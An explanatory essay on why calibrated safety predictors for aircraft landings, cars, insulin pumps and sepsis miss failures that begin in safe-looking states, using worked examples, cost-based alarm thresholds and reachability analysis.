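# Why safety predictors miss failures that begin in safe-looking states

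## What a safety predictor sees and what counts as a miss

A safety predictor is a program that reads recent data from a machine or a patient and estimates whether something will soon go wrong. Engineers have built them for aircraft, cars, robots and insulin pumps, and medical researchers build them for sepsis and epileptic seizures. A pilot, a nurse or another program receives the estimate and can act before the harm occurs. All of these predictors miss some failures. Some misses are ordinary errors that more data or better training would reduce. Misses are harder to reduce when the failure starts from a safe-looking state, meaning a situation whose observed data usually come before a safe outcome.

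A hard landing at Munich on 3 July 2017 began in a safe-looking state. Flight data in *Airbus A319-111, G-EZAW* (2018), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), show a stable approach in good weather, with the aircraft correctly configured and at the right speed. The co-pilot was flying by hand because a flight management computer had frozen at about 1,500 feet. Near 30 feet he pushed the sidestick forward, and the nose dropped when it should have been rising. The commander called "watch it" about half a second before touchdown. The aircraft hit the runway at 3.01 g, damaging the nose gear and the right main gear. The investigators could not determine why the co-pilot pushed the sidestick forward.

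*E-Pilots* (2022) describes a hard-landing predictor for the cockpit, meant to help crews decide whether to abandon a landing. If one had been running at Munich and had made its last estimate at 50 feet, a low risk would have been a reasonable estimate because the approach was normal. The frozen computer might have raised the estimate a little, since the AAIB thought distraction and workload possibly contributed, but crews would not abandon every landing that a pilot flies by hand. AAIB's *Airbus A319-111, G-EZFV* (2013) describes a similar case at Luton, a 2.99 g touchdown after an approach that was still stable at 50 feet.

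### The parts of a predictor

The observation window is the stretch of recent measurements and actions that the predictor receives as input. The prediction horizon is how far past the end of the window it must predict failures. *The impact of recency and adequacy of historical information on sepsis predictions* gives a simple formal definition of both. At time *t*, a window of size *w* holds the patient's measurements from *t* − *w* + 1 up to *t*. The label is 1 if sepsis occurs within *h* hours after *t*, and 0 otherwise.

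In live use, the window usually slides forward as the program drops the oldest readings, adds new ones, and estimates again. Some hospital models instead make one prediction from a fixed window. *Incorporating repeated measurements into prediction models in the critical care setting* gives the example of predicting death in hospital from data collected in the first 24 hours of intensive care.

Some researchers predict safety at a single future moment instead of "within *h* hours". In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predict whether a camera-steered car will be on its track, and they formally define safety at exactly *k* steps after the last image. Read literally, this definition counts a car as safe if it slides off the track but is back on it by step *k*, whereas the sepsis rule would count that as a failure.

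Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, forecast a quantity instead of a yes or no. One of their test systems steers an aircraft along a runway and must keep it within 5 metres of the centreline. They forecast the distance from the centreline minus 5 metres over the coming steps, and a value of zero or above is a violation. The forecast is a probability distribution, so they can base the warning on the high end of the predicted values.

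Either way the output comes down to a risk score, often a probability between 0 and 1, and an alarm threshold, the score at which the program raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures and produces more false alarms. (It does nothing to separate two cases with identical windows, which get identical scores.)

Lead time is the time between an alarm and the failure it warns of. It differs from the prediction horizon, though people confuse the two. A predictor with a one-hour horizon may raise its first alarm 55 minutes or two minutes before the failure. The names for these intervals also vary. Sharifi and colleagues call the observation window a "lookback horizon", and hospital researchers often call the prediction horizon a "prediction window". The most confusing term is the "seizure prediction horizon" of epilepsy research, which is a minimum lead time. *Removing artefacts and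 periodically retraining improve performance of neural network-based seizure prediction* describes it as the interval that a true alarm leaves the patient for countermeasures. The seizure should then come within a further "occurrence period", which researchers now often set at 30 minutes.

Predicting further ahead gives more warning but is usually less accurate. *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration*, a review of hospital models, cites a drop in AUROC from 0.88 at the onset of deterioration to 0.74 four hours earlier. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failing case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Using more history can recover some of the lost accuracy. *A machine learning approach for predicting 72-hour mortality of hypothermic patients* found that accuracy rose as the observation window grew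 from one hour to four.

### Where the decisive input can lie

The decisive input is the action or outside event without which the failure would not have happened. At Munich it was the forward push. The decisive input can lie in three places relative to the observation window.

```
before the window        inside the window          after the window
      opens               but unmeasured                 closes
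        |                        |                          |
--------x--------[===============x===============]----------x----------F--> time
           window opens                    window closes            failure


risk estimated
```

A late input is one that arrives after the window has closed. The Munich push was late for any predictor that made its last estimate at 50 feet, but it would not have been late for one still running at 20 feet, because by then the push was in the data. Whether an input is late therefore depends on when the predictor makes its last estimate, and a later estimate leaves less lead time. At the rate of descent recorded at touchdown, 11.9 feet per second, the last 20 feet take under two seconds. It also isn't obvious that every push should trigger an alarm, because Chan, Sharma and Wheeler (2026), in *Hierarchical regression analysis of FOQA data to predict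 touchdown G*, found that forward-stick landings of the Boeing 787 were only 0.08 g harder on average.

A fact relevant to safety can also be absent from the window even though it is already true at prediction time. Such a fact is a hidden condition. The Munich commander briefly faced one. The A319's two sidesticks have no mechanical link, and each pilot's stick is on the outboard side, where the other pilot can hardly see it. The commander was watching the runway, so for a moment nothing he saw showed the push. Mao and colleagues give a machine example, an aircraft whose structural integrity depends on stresses inside its components, which no camera shows.

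The decisive input may instead be too old to be in the predictor's data. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, simulated a device that reads a glucose sensor and sets an insulin pump. They injected faults into its control software and tested several monitors meant to predict dangerous glucose levels. The monitors are now outdated, but the set-up is still useful. On average, the danger came about three hours after the fault. One monitor, a neural network, received only the last 30 minutes of data. An hour before the danger, its data went back only to an hour and a half before the danger, well after a typical fault had occurred.

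A short window can still contain information about earlier events. The best monitor in that study checked each insulin command against a set of rules, which used an estimate of the insulin still active in the body. The software works out that estimate from earlier doses. A short window that includes a variable like this loses much less information.

### Misses, false alarms and their rates

A missed failure is a failure with no alarm in time. A false alarm is an alarm that no failure would have followed, even if nobody had acted on it. This definition has to be hypothetical because if a crew abandons a landing after an alarm, nobody finds out how that landing would have gone.

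The miss rate is the share of failures that the predictor misses, and sensitivity is the share it catches, so the two add up to 100%. Specificity is the share of safe cases that pass without an alarm. The base rate is the share of all cases that end in failure. In an invented example, an airline makes 100,000 landings and 100 of them are hard, so the base rate is 0.1%. A predictor that catches 70 of the hard landings has a sensitivity of 70% and a miss rate of 30%. If its specificity is 99%, it also raises 999 false alarms. A program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9% of the landings correctly, which is why accuracy is nearly useless for judging predictors of rare failures.

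"Missed failure" is less ambiguous than the usual term, "false negative", though clumsier. In medicine, a positive result normally means something bad, such as a disease or a seizure, so a false negative is a miss. Mao and colleagues instead treat "safe" as the positive class, so their false positives, "actually unsafe situations predicted as safe", are the missed failures.

A false positive in their results is an unsafe case that the predictor passed as safe, so readers used to the medical convention could mistake these misses for false alarms. One of their predictors, a network that goes straight from images to a verdict, had a false positive rate of 27% on a simulated racing car at a horizon of 60 steps and 54% at 180 steps. At the longer horizon, the network therefore passed more than half of the unsafe cases as safe. Its F1 score, a common summary that here rewards correct "safe" verdicts,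 was still 74 out of 100.

### How counting changes the score

Even with the terms fixed, the same alarms can produce quite different rates. Everything depends on what counts as one case.

| Unit of counting | Missed failure | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Each moment | A moment before a failure, within the horizon, with no alarm | A moment with an alarm and no failure within the horizon |
| Each whole run | A run that ends in failure with no alarm anywhere in it | A safe run with at least one alarm |
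| Tolerance window of length δ | A failure with no alarm in the δ before it | An alarm with no failure in the δ after it |

Zhou and colleagues used a tolerance window because an alarm should come before the danger, and a strict moment-by-moment comparison can count such an alarm as wrong. With the window, one alarm shortly before the danger is enough. An alarm that comes more than δ before the danger still counts as false.

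They also scored the same monitors per whole simulation. For one monitor, a decision tree, the false-alarm rate was 8% with the tolerance window and 56% per simulation. On a second patient simulator, the rates were 20% and 99.7%. The per-simulation rates are higher because each simulation had 150 steps, and one false alarm at any step counts against the whole simulation. If the 8% had fallen independently on each step, nearly every simulation would have had a false alarm, so the alarms must have clustered in some simulations. Miss rates can be lower per simulation. On the second simulator, another monitor, a small neural network, missed 45% with the tolerance window and 30% per simulation.

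Neither figure is more correct than the other, but a patient who has to live with the device overnight probably cares about the per-night figure. Epilepsy researchers often report false predictions per hour, according to *The performance evaluation of the state-of-the-art EEG-based seizure prediction models*. That measure is easier to picture than either figure.

A worse problem with whole-run counting is that it can credit an alarm that comes too late to help. It would count the commander's "watch it" at Munich as a successful prediction. Zhou and colleagues guard against the opposite error by splitting each run at the moment of the fault, so that an alarm before the fault doesn't count as predicting a danger after it. But their tolerance window runs up to the danger itself, so the commander's call would still count. They report lead time separately, which helps. The epilepsy approach is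 stricter because an alarm counts as true only if it comes at least a fixed interval before the seizure.

It also matters when a predictor is tested. *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* compares several designs for sepsis. In one, the model makes a single prediction for each patient, exactly 12 hours before onset for those with sepsis and at a time that depends on a random draw for the others. In another, the researchers divide the whole hospital stay into chunks of, for example, eight hours and label each one. Staff on a real ward don't know in advance when sepsis will begin, so only the chunked design resembles the predictions a nurse would get.

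### Predictors, detectors and safety filters

A predictor estimates the risk of a failure that has not begun, while a detector recognises one that is under way or already over. The A319 has a detector for hard landings. If the touchdown exceeds 2.6 g or the rate of descent exceeds 9 feet per second, the aircraft prints a report and engineers must inspect the aircraft for damage. At Munich the detector worked correctly, but it could not have prevented the hard landing because it reports only after touchdown. The distinction blurs when prediction horizons are very short, and a scoring rule that accepts last-moment alarms will make a detector look like an excellent predictor.

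A safety filter goes further than either by checking each proposed action and replacing those it classifies as unsafe. Zhou and colleagues used their monitors this way in a further experiment. When a monitor flagged an insulin command as unsafe, the software replaced it with a command for no insulin if glucose was likely to fall too low, or for a fixed maximum dose if glucose was likely to rise too high.

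With the same substitution rule, the rule-based monitor prevented 54% of the dangerous episodes and caused 8 new ones, while the decision tree prevented 40% and caused 227. Counted per simulation, both monitors missed at most about 1% of the dangers, so missed alarms can hardly explain the 46% of episodes that the rule-based monitor failed to prevent. Zhou and colleagues partly blame the equipment, because they had only an insulin pump, which can't take back insulin it has already delivered. A low miss rate therefore doesn't show how many failures the warnings prevent, which has to be measured separately.

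## Why even a well-calibrated predictor misses these failures

A predictor is calibrated when its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so about one in ten of the cases it rates at 10% risk should fail. Calibration makes a score easier to act on, but a calibrated predictor can still miss every failure that starts from a safe-looking state, even when it makes the best possible use of its observation window.

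### Two cars in one lane

In an invented example, two cars drive in the same lane at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 30 metres apart. A predictor in the rear car reads both speeds and the gap. In 1% of such cases, the front car brakes hard just after the window closes, slowing at 8 m/s². In the other 99%, both cars drive on.

A front car that brakes this hard stops after 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. The rear driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and covers 30 metres in that time. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres. The rear car needs 63.3 metres to stop but has only 55, which is the 30-metre gap plus the 25 metres the front car travels while braking. The rear car is still moving at 10 m/s when it hits the front car.

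Suppose 10,000 windows like this are identical in every measurement, and 100 of them end in a crash. A predictor that outputs 1% for each window is perfectly calibrated. With an alarm threshold of 5%, it never raises an alarm and misses all 100 crashes. With a threshold of 1%, it raises an alarm for all 10,000 windows, and 9,900 of those alarms are false.

No threshold does better, because identical windows get identical scores. Random alarms don't help either. Alarms for a random 30% of the windows would catch about 30 crashes and add about 2,970 false alarms, so 99 alarms in 100 would still be false.

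### The best available risk estimate

The 1% is an average over things the predictor can't see. Let *h* stand for the contents of the window, *z* for the hidden conditions and *u* for the late inputs. The best risk estimate from the window alone is

*r*(*h*) = P(failure | *h*) = Σ P(failure | *h*, *z*, *u*) × P(*z*, *u* | *h*)

where the sum runs over every combination of *z* and *u*. Each combination has its own risk, and the formula weights that risk by how often the combination occurs with such a window. In the two-car example there is no hidden condition and *u* has two values, hard braking and no braking, so the sum is 1 × 0.01 + 0 × 0.99 = 0.01.

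"Best" has a precise meaning here. Score each case as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. A predictor that outputs *p* for every case with window *h* then has an average squared error of

*r*(*h*) × (1 − *r*(*h*)) + (*p* − *r*(*h*))²

The second term is zero when *p* equals *r*(*h*), and good training brings it close to zero. The first term doesn't depend on *p*, so training can't reduce it.

The weights in *r*(*h*) come from what people and machines usually do. A forward push as harmful as the one at Munich is rare after a stable approach, so it would have added little to *r*(*h*) at 50 feet.

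Calibration is a weaker property than giving *r*(*h*) for every window. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates the difference with a cancer-risk model that gives a group of patients a risk of 60%. The model is calibrated if 60% of the group has cancer, even if the rate is 100% in one half of the group and 20% in the other. If the patients' data distinguish the two halves, the model has grouped patients it could have told apart. Statisticians call the resulting error grouping loss.

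A predictor with a large grouping loss can miss failures that a better one would catch. The two-car predictor has no grouping loss, because its windows are identical. But it still misses every crash at the 5% threshold, even though it outputs exactly *r*(*h*).

### When an alarm is worth raising

Whether 5% is a sensible threshold depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let *c*_F be the cost of a false alarm and *c*_M the cost of a missed failure, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. An alarm is false with probability 1 − *r*(*h*), so raising one costs (1 − *r*(*h*)) × *c*_F on average. Staying silent costs *r*(*h*) × *c*_M on average. Raising the alarm is at least as good as staying silent when

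*r*(*h*) ≥ *c*_F / (*c*_F + *c*_M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this threshold in which correct decisions can have costs too. The threshold can be far below 50%. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large credit card transaction even though it is probably legitimate.

A threshold of 5% is right if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The table gives total penalties for the 10,000 two-car windows, counting each false alarm as 1.

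| Cost of a miss | Best threshold | Total cost with no alarms | Total cost with an alarm every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 1,900 | 9,900 |
| 99 | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 99,900 | 9,900 |

In the first row, staying silent is by far the better choice, even though it misses all 100 crashes. Whenever a window's *r*(*h*) is below the threshold, the predictor likewise stays silent and misses every failure that follows. A better model can't change this, because *r*(*h*) is already the best estimate that the window allows. A better rule for turning scores into alarms can't change it either. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) proved in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that applying the cost-based threshold to calibrated scores gives the best expected result of any rule that uses the scores alone.

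A low risk per window can still lead to many misses, because safe-looking windows are so common. If a large fleet met the two-car window a million times, a predictor that raised no alarm would miss 10,000 crashes.

In the last row of the table, a miss is so much worse than a false alarm that the predictor should raise an alarm every time two cars are this close at this speed. That may well be the right policy for severe accidents, but it is no longer useful prediction, because the predictor doesn't distinguish between these cases. A fixed rule about following distance would do the same job. With these numbers, the rule would require a gap of at least 38.3 metres.

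In practice, responding to an alarm has a cost even when the alarm is correct. A crew that abandons a landing uses the same fuel and time whether or not the landing would have been hard. Elkan warns that people often get such costs wrong by measuring different outcomes against different baselines. A simpler accounting uses *a* for the cost of responding to an alarm, *L* for the loss from a failure, and *e* for the share of failures that the response prevents. Responding is worthwhile when *a* is at most *r*(*h*) × *e* × *L*, so the threshold for *r*(*h*) is *a* / (*e* × *L*).

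In the invented airline described earlier, one landing in a thousand is hard. Suppose a normal-looking approach has that same risk and abandoning it always prevents the hard landing. An alarm would then be worthwhile only if a hard landing were at least 1,000 times as bad as an abandoned approach. If abandoning the approach worked only half the time, a hard landing would have to be at least 2,000 times as bad.

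All of this applies to a single estimate. A predictor that runs continuously may detect the braking in a later window and raise an alarm then, but with less time left to respond.

### What knowing the late input would change

The term *r*(*h*) × (1 − *r*(*h*)) in the squared error is the variance of the outcome among cases with the same window. For the two cars it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. A standard identity, the law of total variance, splits it into a part that knowing the late input would remove and a part that would remain:

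Var(*Y* | *h*) = Var(*q*(*u*) | *h*) + E[*q*(*u*) × (1 − *q*(*u*)) | *h*]

*Y* is the outcome, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and *q*(*u*) is the risk of failure given both the window and the late input. The first term on the right measures how much the late input changes the risk. The second is the average uncertainty that remains once the late input is known.

In the original example, whether the front car brakes determines whether the cars crash. The risk *q*(*u*) is therefore always 0 or 1, so the second term is zero and knowing the late input would remove the whole 0.0099.

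In real cases, hidden conditions also affect the outcome. A rear driver who starts braking within 1.08 seconds stops in time. Suppose 30% of drivers are that quick, the window doesn't show which ones, and their quickness is unrelated to whether the front car brakes. Hard braking then causes a crash in 70% of cases, so the overall risk falls to 0.7% and the variance to 0.00695.

| What an observer knows besides the window | Variance removed | Variance left |
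|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.00695 |
| Whether the front car will brake | 0.00485 | 0.00210 |
| Whether the rear driver is quick | 0.00002 | 0.00693 |
| Both | 0.00695 | 0 |

Knowing whether the front car will brake removes about 70% of the variance, and how quick the driver is then accounts for the rest. Knowing only how quick the driver is removes about 0.3%, because most slow drivers never face hard braking. The two causes work together, so the share of the uncertainty due to each depends on which one the observer learns first.

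A small reduction in variance can still be useful. If the alarm threshold were 0.8%, a predictor given data on which drivers were slow would raise alarms only for those 7,000 cases, whose risk is 1%, and catch all 70 crashes. Without that data, it would assign every case a risk of 0.7% and raise no alarms. The value of a new measurement therefore depends on whether it moves some cases across the threshold, which can't be determined from the reduction in variance alone.

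### Unavoidable, likely and possible failures

Control engineers and roboticists have for decades studied the related problem of finding the states from which a machine can still avoid failure. A state here means everything about the machine and its surroundings that affects what happens next, whether or not a sensor records it. An input is anything not yet settled, such as the machine's own next actions or another driver's braking. Three sets of states help locate the missed failures.

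- The **unavoidable set** contains the states from which every input leads to failure within the prediction horizon.
- The **likely set** contains the states from which usual behaviour leads to failure with a probability at or above the alarm threshold.
- The **possible set** contains the states from which at least one input leads to failure.

The sets are nested. If failure is unavoidable, its probability is 1, so the state is also in the likely set. And failure can't be likely unless some input leads to it. The table shows which sets four situations belong to, using a threshold of 5% and a horizon of ten seconds.

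| Situation | Possible | Likely | Unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars at 20 m/s, 500 metres apart | No | No | No |
| Two cars at 20 m/s, 30 metres apart, crash risk 1% | Yes | No | No |
| The same two cars nearing a queue, crash risk 20% | Yes | Yes | No |
| A car at 100 km/h, 2 metres from a wall | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The wall example comes from *The region of inevitable collision*, which also says the region is much larger at higher speeds. Even when braking at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 48 metres to stop. In robotics, *Inevitable collision states* introduced the idea under that name. A robot is in such a state if it will eventually collide with something whatever path it follows from there. The definition accounts for how both the robot and the obstacles can move.

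In viability theory, a branch of mathematics, the viability kernel is the set of states from which a controller can avoid failure for all time (*Safe Value Functions*, 2021). From any state outside the kernel, failure follows within finite time, even though nothing may have gone wrong yet. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm yanking up an open bag of sweets by its bottom. For a moment no sweets are on the table, but slowing down or turning the bag can no longer prevent the spill.

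### Computing the sets

The method that Nakamura and colleagues build on, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, finds such doomed states by working backwards from failure. It first gives every state a safety margin, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative once the failure has happened. It then gives each state a value *V*:

*V*(state) = the smaller of (its own margin) and (the highest *V* that any next action can reach)

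A state gets a negative value if every action from it leads directly to failure. A state also gets a negative value if every action from it leads to states that already have one, and this continues backwards until the values stop changing. The states with negative values are then those from which failure is unavoidable.

The other two sets need only a small change to the procedure. Taking the lowest reachable *V* instead of the highest gives the possible set, because one bad action is then enough to make a state count as unsafe. The calculation for the likely set uses probabilities instead of margins. A failed state has a risk of 1, and any other state has the average risk of the states that usually follow it. So the three calculations differ in whether they assume the best next input, the worst or the usual mix, which is what a calibrated predictor's score reflects.

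Mitchell (2006), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, compared eight versions of these calculations. If the input is the worst possible, all of them are suitable for safety analysis. If it is the best possible, only the "backward reach tube" always gives correct results. A tube covers failure at any time *within* a period, whereas a reachable set in the narrow sense covers failure *at exactly* one time. A skidding car shows why this matters. The driver may be able to choose whether to hit a post early or late. For each exact moment, some way of steering avoids being at the post just then, but no way of steering avoids it throughout. (The same distinction separated the "at exactly *k* steps" and "within *h* hours" definitions of safety.)

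Engineers often assume the best from the machine's own controls and the worst from everything else. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) describes this as a two-player game. In *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), the opposing player may react to the controls applied so far but can't anticipate later ones. Being able to react still gives it an advantage, so the resulting safety estimate is conservative.

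Whether the front car can force a crash in the two-car example depends on what the analyst counts as a control. If the rear car can start braking immediately, it stops in 33.3 metres and has at least 55 available, so the front car can't force a crash. If the analyst instead treats the driver's 1.5-second delay as fixed, the front car can force one by braking hard. Both calculations can be correct, but only the second describes how people actually drive.

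### Where the missed failures start

Suppose a predictor has access to the whole state, computes the true risk and uses the right threshold. It then raises an alarm for every state in the likely set and for no other. Every failure starts in a state in the possible set, because the inputs that occurred led from that state to the failure. The predictor therefore misses exactly the failures that start in states inside the possible set but outside the likely set.

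When some conditions are hidden, different states can produce the same window. An aircraft with a badly cracked part may already be in the unavoidable set, but if nearly all aircraft with the same sensor readings are sound, *r*(*h*) is still low and the predictor raises no alarm. So a miss caused by a hidden condition can start in any of the three sets, while a miss caused purely by a late input starts where failure is possible but unlikely.

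An alarm for every state that could lead to failure would go off during much of ordinary life. On a two-lane road, for example, almost any oncoming car could swerve across the line. Roboticists have run into a similar problem even when looking only for states where a collision is inevitable. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* reports that in crowds this set often became so large that a robot had to stop and wait too often. The paper instead gives each state a collision probability and lets the robot accept a certain level of risk. Safety filters built on reachable sets face the same trade-off between accepting risk and blocking too many actions.

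*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, describes one way to calculate such a probability for cars. The method divides another car's possible positions and speeds into cells, and its possible inputs into ranges. For each cell and input range, it calculates the region the car could reach in one time step. The chance of moving to another cell is the share of that region's volume that lies in that cell. Repeating this calculation gives a spread of likely positions, which the method compares with the planned path of the user's car.

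This puts the robot or car back in the position of the calibrated predictor. It can now move through traffic, but it risks some collisions that it could have foreseen as possible. Volume is also an imperfect stand-in for probability, since drivers aren't spread evenly over every position they can reach. The result is calibrated only if the method's assumptions match how people drive.

*Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Yin, 2019) gives the exact condition under which faults can be predicted perfectly in a machine with a finite number of states. A boundary state is one from which the next event may be a fault. An indicator state is one from which a fault is certain within a finite number of steps. A predictor can avoid both missed faults and false alarms only if, on every route to a boundary state, the observations at some point rule out every state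 except indicator states.

The two-car example fails this test if the fault is the front car's hard braking. Ordinary following is a boundary state because the braking may come next, but it isn't an indicator state, since the braking isn't inevitable. If the fault is the crash, the example passes as long as the predictor can observe the braking, because the crash is then certain if the rear driver reacts as slowly as assumed. But Yin's basic condition doesn't require the alarm to come early enough to be useful, so a system can be predictable in this sense and still give the driver very little time. Yin mentions a variant that also measures how early the alarm can come.

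### Whether more data or a larger model would help

A larger model trained on more data would not learn to pick out the crashes if the windows are identical. With 10,000 windows, a model can estimate the 1% risk with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, and with a million, about 0.01. More data therefore gives stronger evidence that the risk is below 5%. A badly trained model might catch more of these crashes by arbitrarily assigning some of the windows a 6% risk, but it would raise about 99 false alarms for every crash it caught.

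Networks predict very well when their input determines the outcome. In *How to Learn a Model Checker*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to predict whether a simulated system would reach an unsafe state within a time limit. The systems were a spiking neuron, an inverted pendulum and a quadcopter controller. Each network received the complete state, and the simulations had no randomness, so identical inputs always led to identical outcomes. With data sets of only 5,000 to 20,000 samples, the best networks were right in 99.82% to 100% of cases, and misses made up at most 0.07% of all test cases. Such small networks could do so well because the set-up had no late inputs or hidden conditions.

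The objection is right when the window contains information that the current model ignores. Suppose the windows are no longer identical, and the rear car's camera shows brake lights further up the road in 500 of the 10,000. If 60 of the 100 crashes follow those 500 windows, the risk is 12% when the lights are visible and about 0.4% when they aren't. A model that learns to recognise the lights can catch those 60 crashes at the same 5% threshold, with 440 false alarms, and the AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.78. It still misses the other 40 crashes because their predicted risk is below the threshold.

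A result in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* gives a rough idea of when such an improvement must exist. Suppose the windows that a calibrated model puts at 1% have true risks, given everything in the window, that vary around that average. If none of them exceeded 5%, the standard deviation of those risks could be at most 2 percentage points, with a fifth of the windows at 5% and the rest at zero. A larger standard deviation therefore means that some windows are above 5% and should trigger an alarm but don't. The standard deviation is about 2.5 points in the brake-light example and zero in the original two-car example.

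Nobody can measure this spread directly, because nobody knows the true risk of each window. *Beyond calibration* estimates a lower bound on it by dividing cases with the same score into groups by their other features and comparing the groups' failure rates. Different rates show that a better model could predict failures better, but similar rates don't rule out a spread, because another division might reveal a difference. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in modern image and language networks, especially on data unlike the training data. It would be surprising if safety predictors had none, so some of their misses are probably avoidable.

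Another common suggestion is to rebalance the training data, since failures are so rare. For a model that uses a 50% threshold, Elkan showed how many safe cases to remove to get the effect of any other threshold. To get the effect of a 5% threshold, an engineer keeps one safe case in 19. The two-car data then have 100 crashes and about 521 safe cases, so the model estimates a risk of about 16% and gives no warning. For a 1% threshold, the engineer keeps one in 99, which leaves 100 of each, and the model estimates a risk of 50%, exactly at its threshold. Rebalancing moves the threshold without adding any information, so Elkan recommends training on the original data and setting the threshold explicitly.

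Measuring something new does add information. Researchers call uncertainty about the best model *epistemic* and the randomness that even the best model can't predict *aleatoric*. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) points out that the usual view, that only epistemic uncertainty is reducible, depends on keeping the inputs fixed. In its example, two classes overlap when a model uses one feature but separate completely when it also uses a second, so the apparent randomness came from the missing feature. *JUCAL* (2026) recommends collecting more samples to reduce epistemic uncertainty and measuring more features per sample to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. However, adding features typically raises epistemic uncertainty because the model has more to learn.

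Even epistemic uncertainty doesn't always shrink with more data of the same kind. Young (2026) proves this with a small counterexample in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. The example has a bit whose value is unknown. In one setting, every recorded outcome is a fair coin flip unrelated to the bit. In a second setting, the outcome equals the bit. A model trained only in the first setting can only guess about the second, however much data it gets, but a single observation from the second setting removes all the uncertainty. A fleet that has driven only on dry roads is in a similar position when it has to predict what happens on ice. In a noisier version where a small share of the data comes from the second setting, halving that share roughly doubles the number of cases needed.

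The front driver's braking is a harder problem than Young's unknown bit because each front driver makes a new decision. The bit stays the same, so one good observation settles it permanently.

Engineers sometimes train several networks separately and treat disagreement among them as a warning that the model lacks knowledge, but this is unreliable too. Young proves that under some forms of training the disagreement shrinks to zero while the uncertainty stays the same. In experiments, the disagreement fell about a thousandfold. In the two-car example, well-trained networks would all agree on the correct risk of 1%.

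## Actions and events that come after the prediction

In the two-car example, the window contained no sign of the braking. Real data usually contain some sign of what is coming, so it matters how much of the outcome is still undetermined when a predictor makes its last useful estimate. Landings are good for studying this because much of what matters happens within half a minute, and aircraft recorders store both the pilot's control movements and the aircraft's response up to touchdown.

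### From a stable approach to the runway

Airlines want an aircraft to be on a stabilised approach well before it reaches the runway, descending on a steady path at a steady speed with its wheels and flaps set for landing. Campbell, Zaal and colleagues (2021) list typical criteria in *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*. The speed should be no more than 5 knots below or 10 to 20 knots above a reference speed. The descent rate should not exceed 1,000 feet per minute, and the engines should be running above idle. Crews check the criteria at a set height, called a gate, usually 1,000 feet in poor visibility and 500 feet in good visibility.

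A crew outside the criteria at the gate should go around, which means adding power, climbing away and trying again. The lowest height at which the procedures call for this choice is the decision height. (On instrument approaches the term has a narrower meaning, the height at which the crew must go around unless they can see the runway.)

At about 30 feet, the pilot begins the flare by pulling back on the controls. The nose rises and the wings produce more lift, which slows the descent. Chan and colleagues describe how the flare can go wrong. If the nose rises too far, the aircraft may stop descending and float above the runway, or lose so much speed that it drops. If the pilot does too little, the aircraft hits the runway descending almost as fast as it did on approach. A sudden tailwind adds to the danger by reducing lift when the aircraft is too low to recover.

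The final part of a landing approach happens quickly. Some of the simulated approaches that Campbell and colleagues studied began at a descent rate of 900 feet per minute, or 15 feet per second. At that rate, an aircraft reaches flare height about 31 seconds after passing 500 feet, 18 seconds after 300 feet and just under five seconds after 100 feet. In a normal landing, the descent from 20 feet to the runway then takes about five more seconds.

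A warning meant to prompt a go-around has to come before the flare, because the crew must notice it and add power, and the aircraft keeps sinking while the engines respond. Crews sometimes go around from a lower height, and may touch the runway while doing so, but a routine warning shouldn't depend on that. For this kind of warning, the whole flare is therefore a late input. Every landing has a flare and only a few flares go badly, whereas hard braking was rare in the two-car example.

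### What a warning at the go-around point achieves

*E-Pilots*, the cockpit predictor mentioned earlier, uses a neural network whose inputs describe how the aircraft's variables change over time. On a data set of 58,177 commercial flights, its predictions at the go-around point, which is early enough to act on them, had an average sensitivity of 85% and an average specificity of 74%.

Those figures are respectable for such an early prediction, but hard landings are so rare that nearly all the alarms would be false. The table assumes 10,000 landings, of which 1% are hard.

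| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard landings | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Other landings | 2,574 | 7,326 | 9,900 |
| All landings | 2,659 | 7,341 | 10,000 |

Only 85 of the 2,659 alarms, or 3.2%, would be right. The alarm is still somewhat informative, because the estimated risk of a hard landing rises from 1% to 3.2% when it sounds and falls to 0.2% when it doesn't. Under the decision rule given earlier, though, a crew should act on the alarm only if a hard landing is at least 31 times as bad as a go-around, assuming that going around always prevents the hard landing.

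The worst hard landings easily meet that condition. Chan and colleagues mention Aeroflot flight SU1492, which landed at 5.85 g in Moscow in 2019 and caught fire, killing 41 people. The plane was overweight and its approach was unstable, so it was not in a safe-looking state. But hard landings rarely cause major damage. They usually lead to an inspection and a delay, and a grounded airliner costs its airline between €10,000 and €150,000 an hour.

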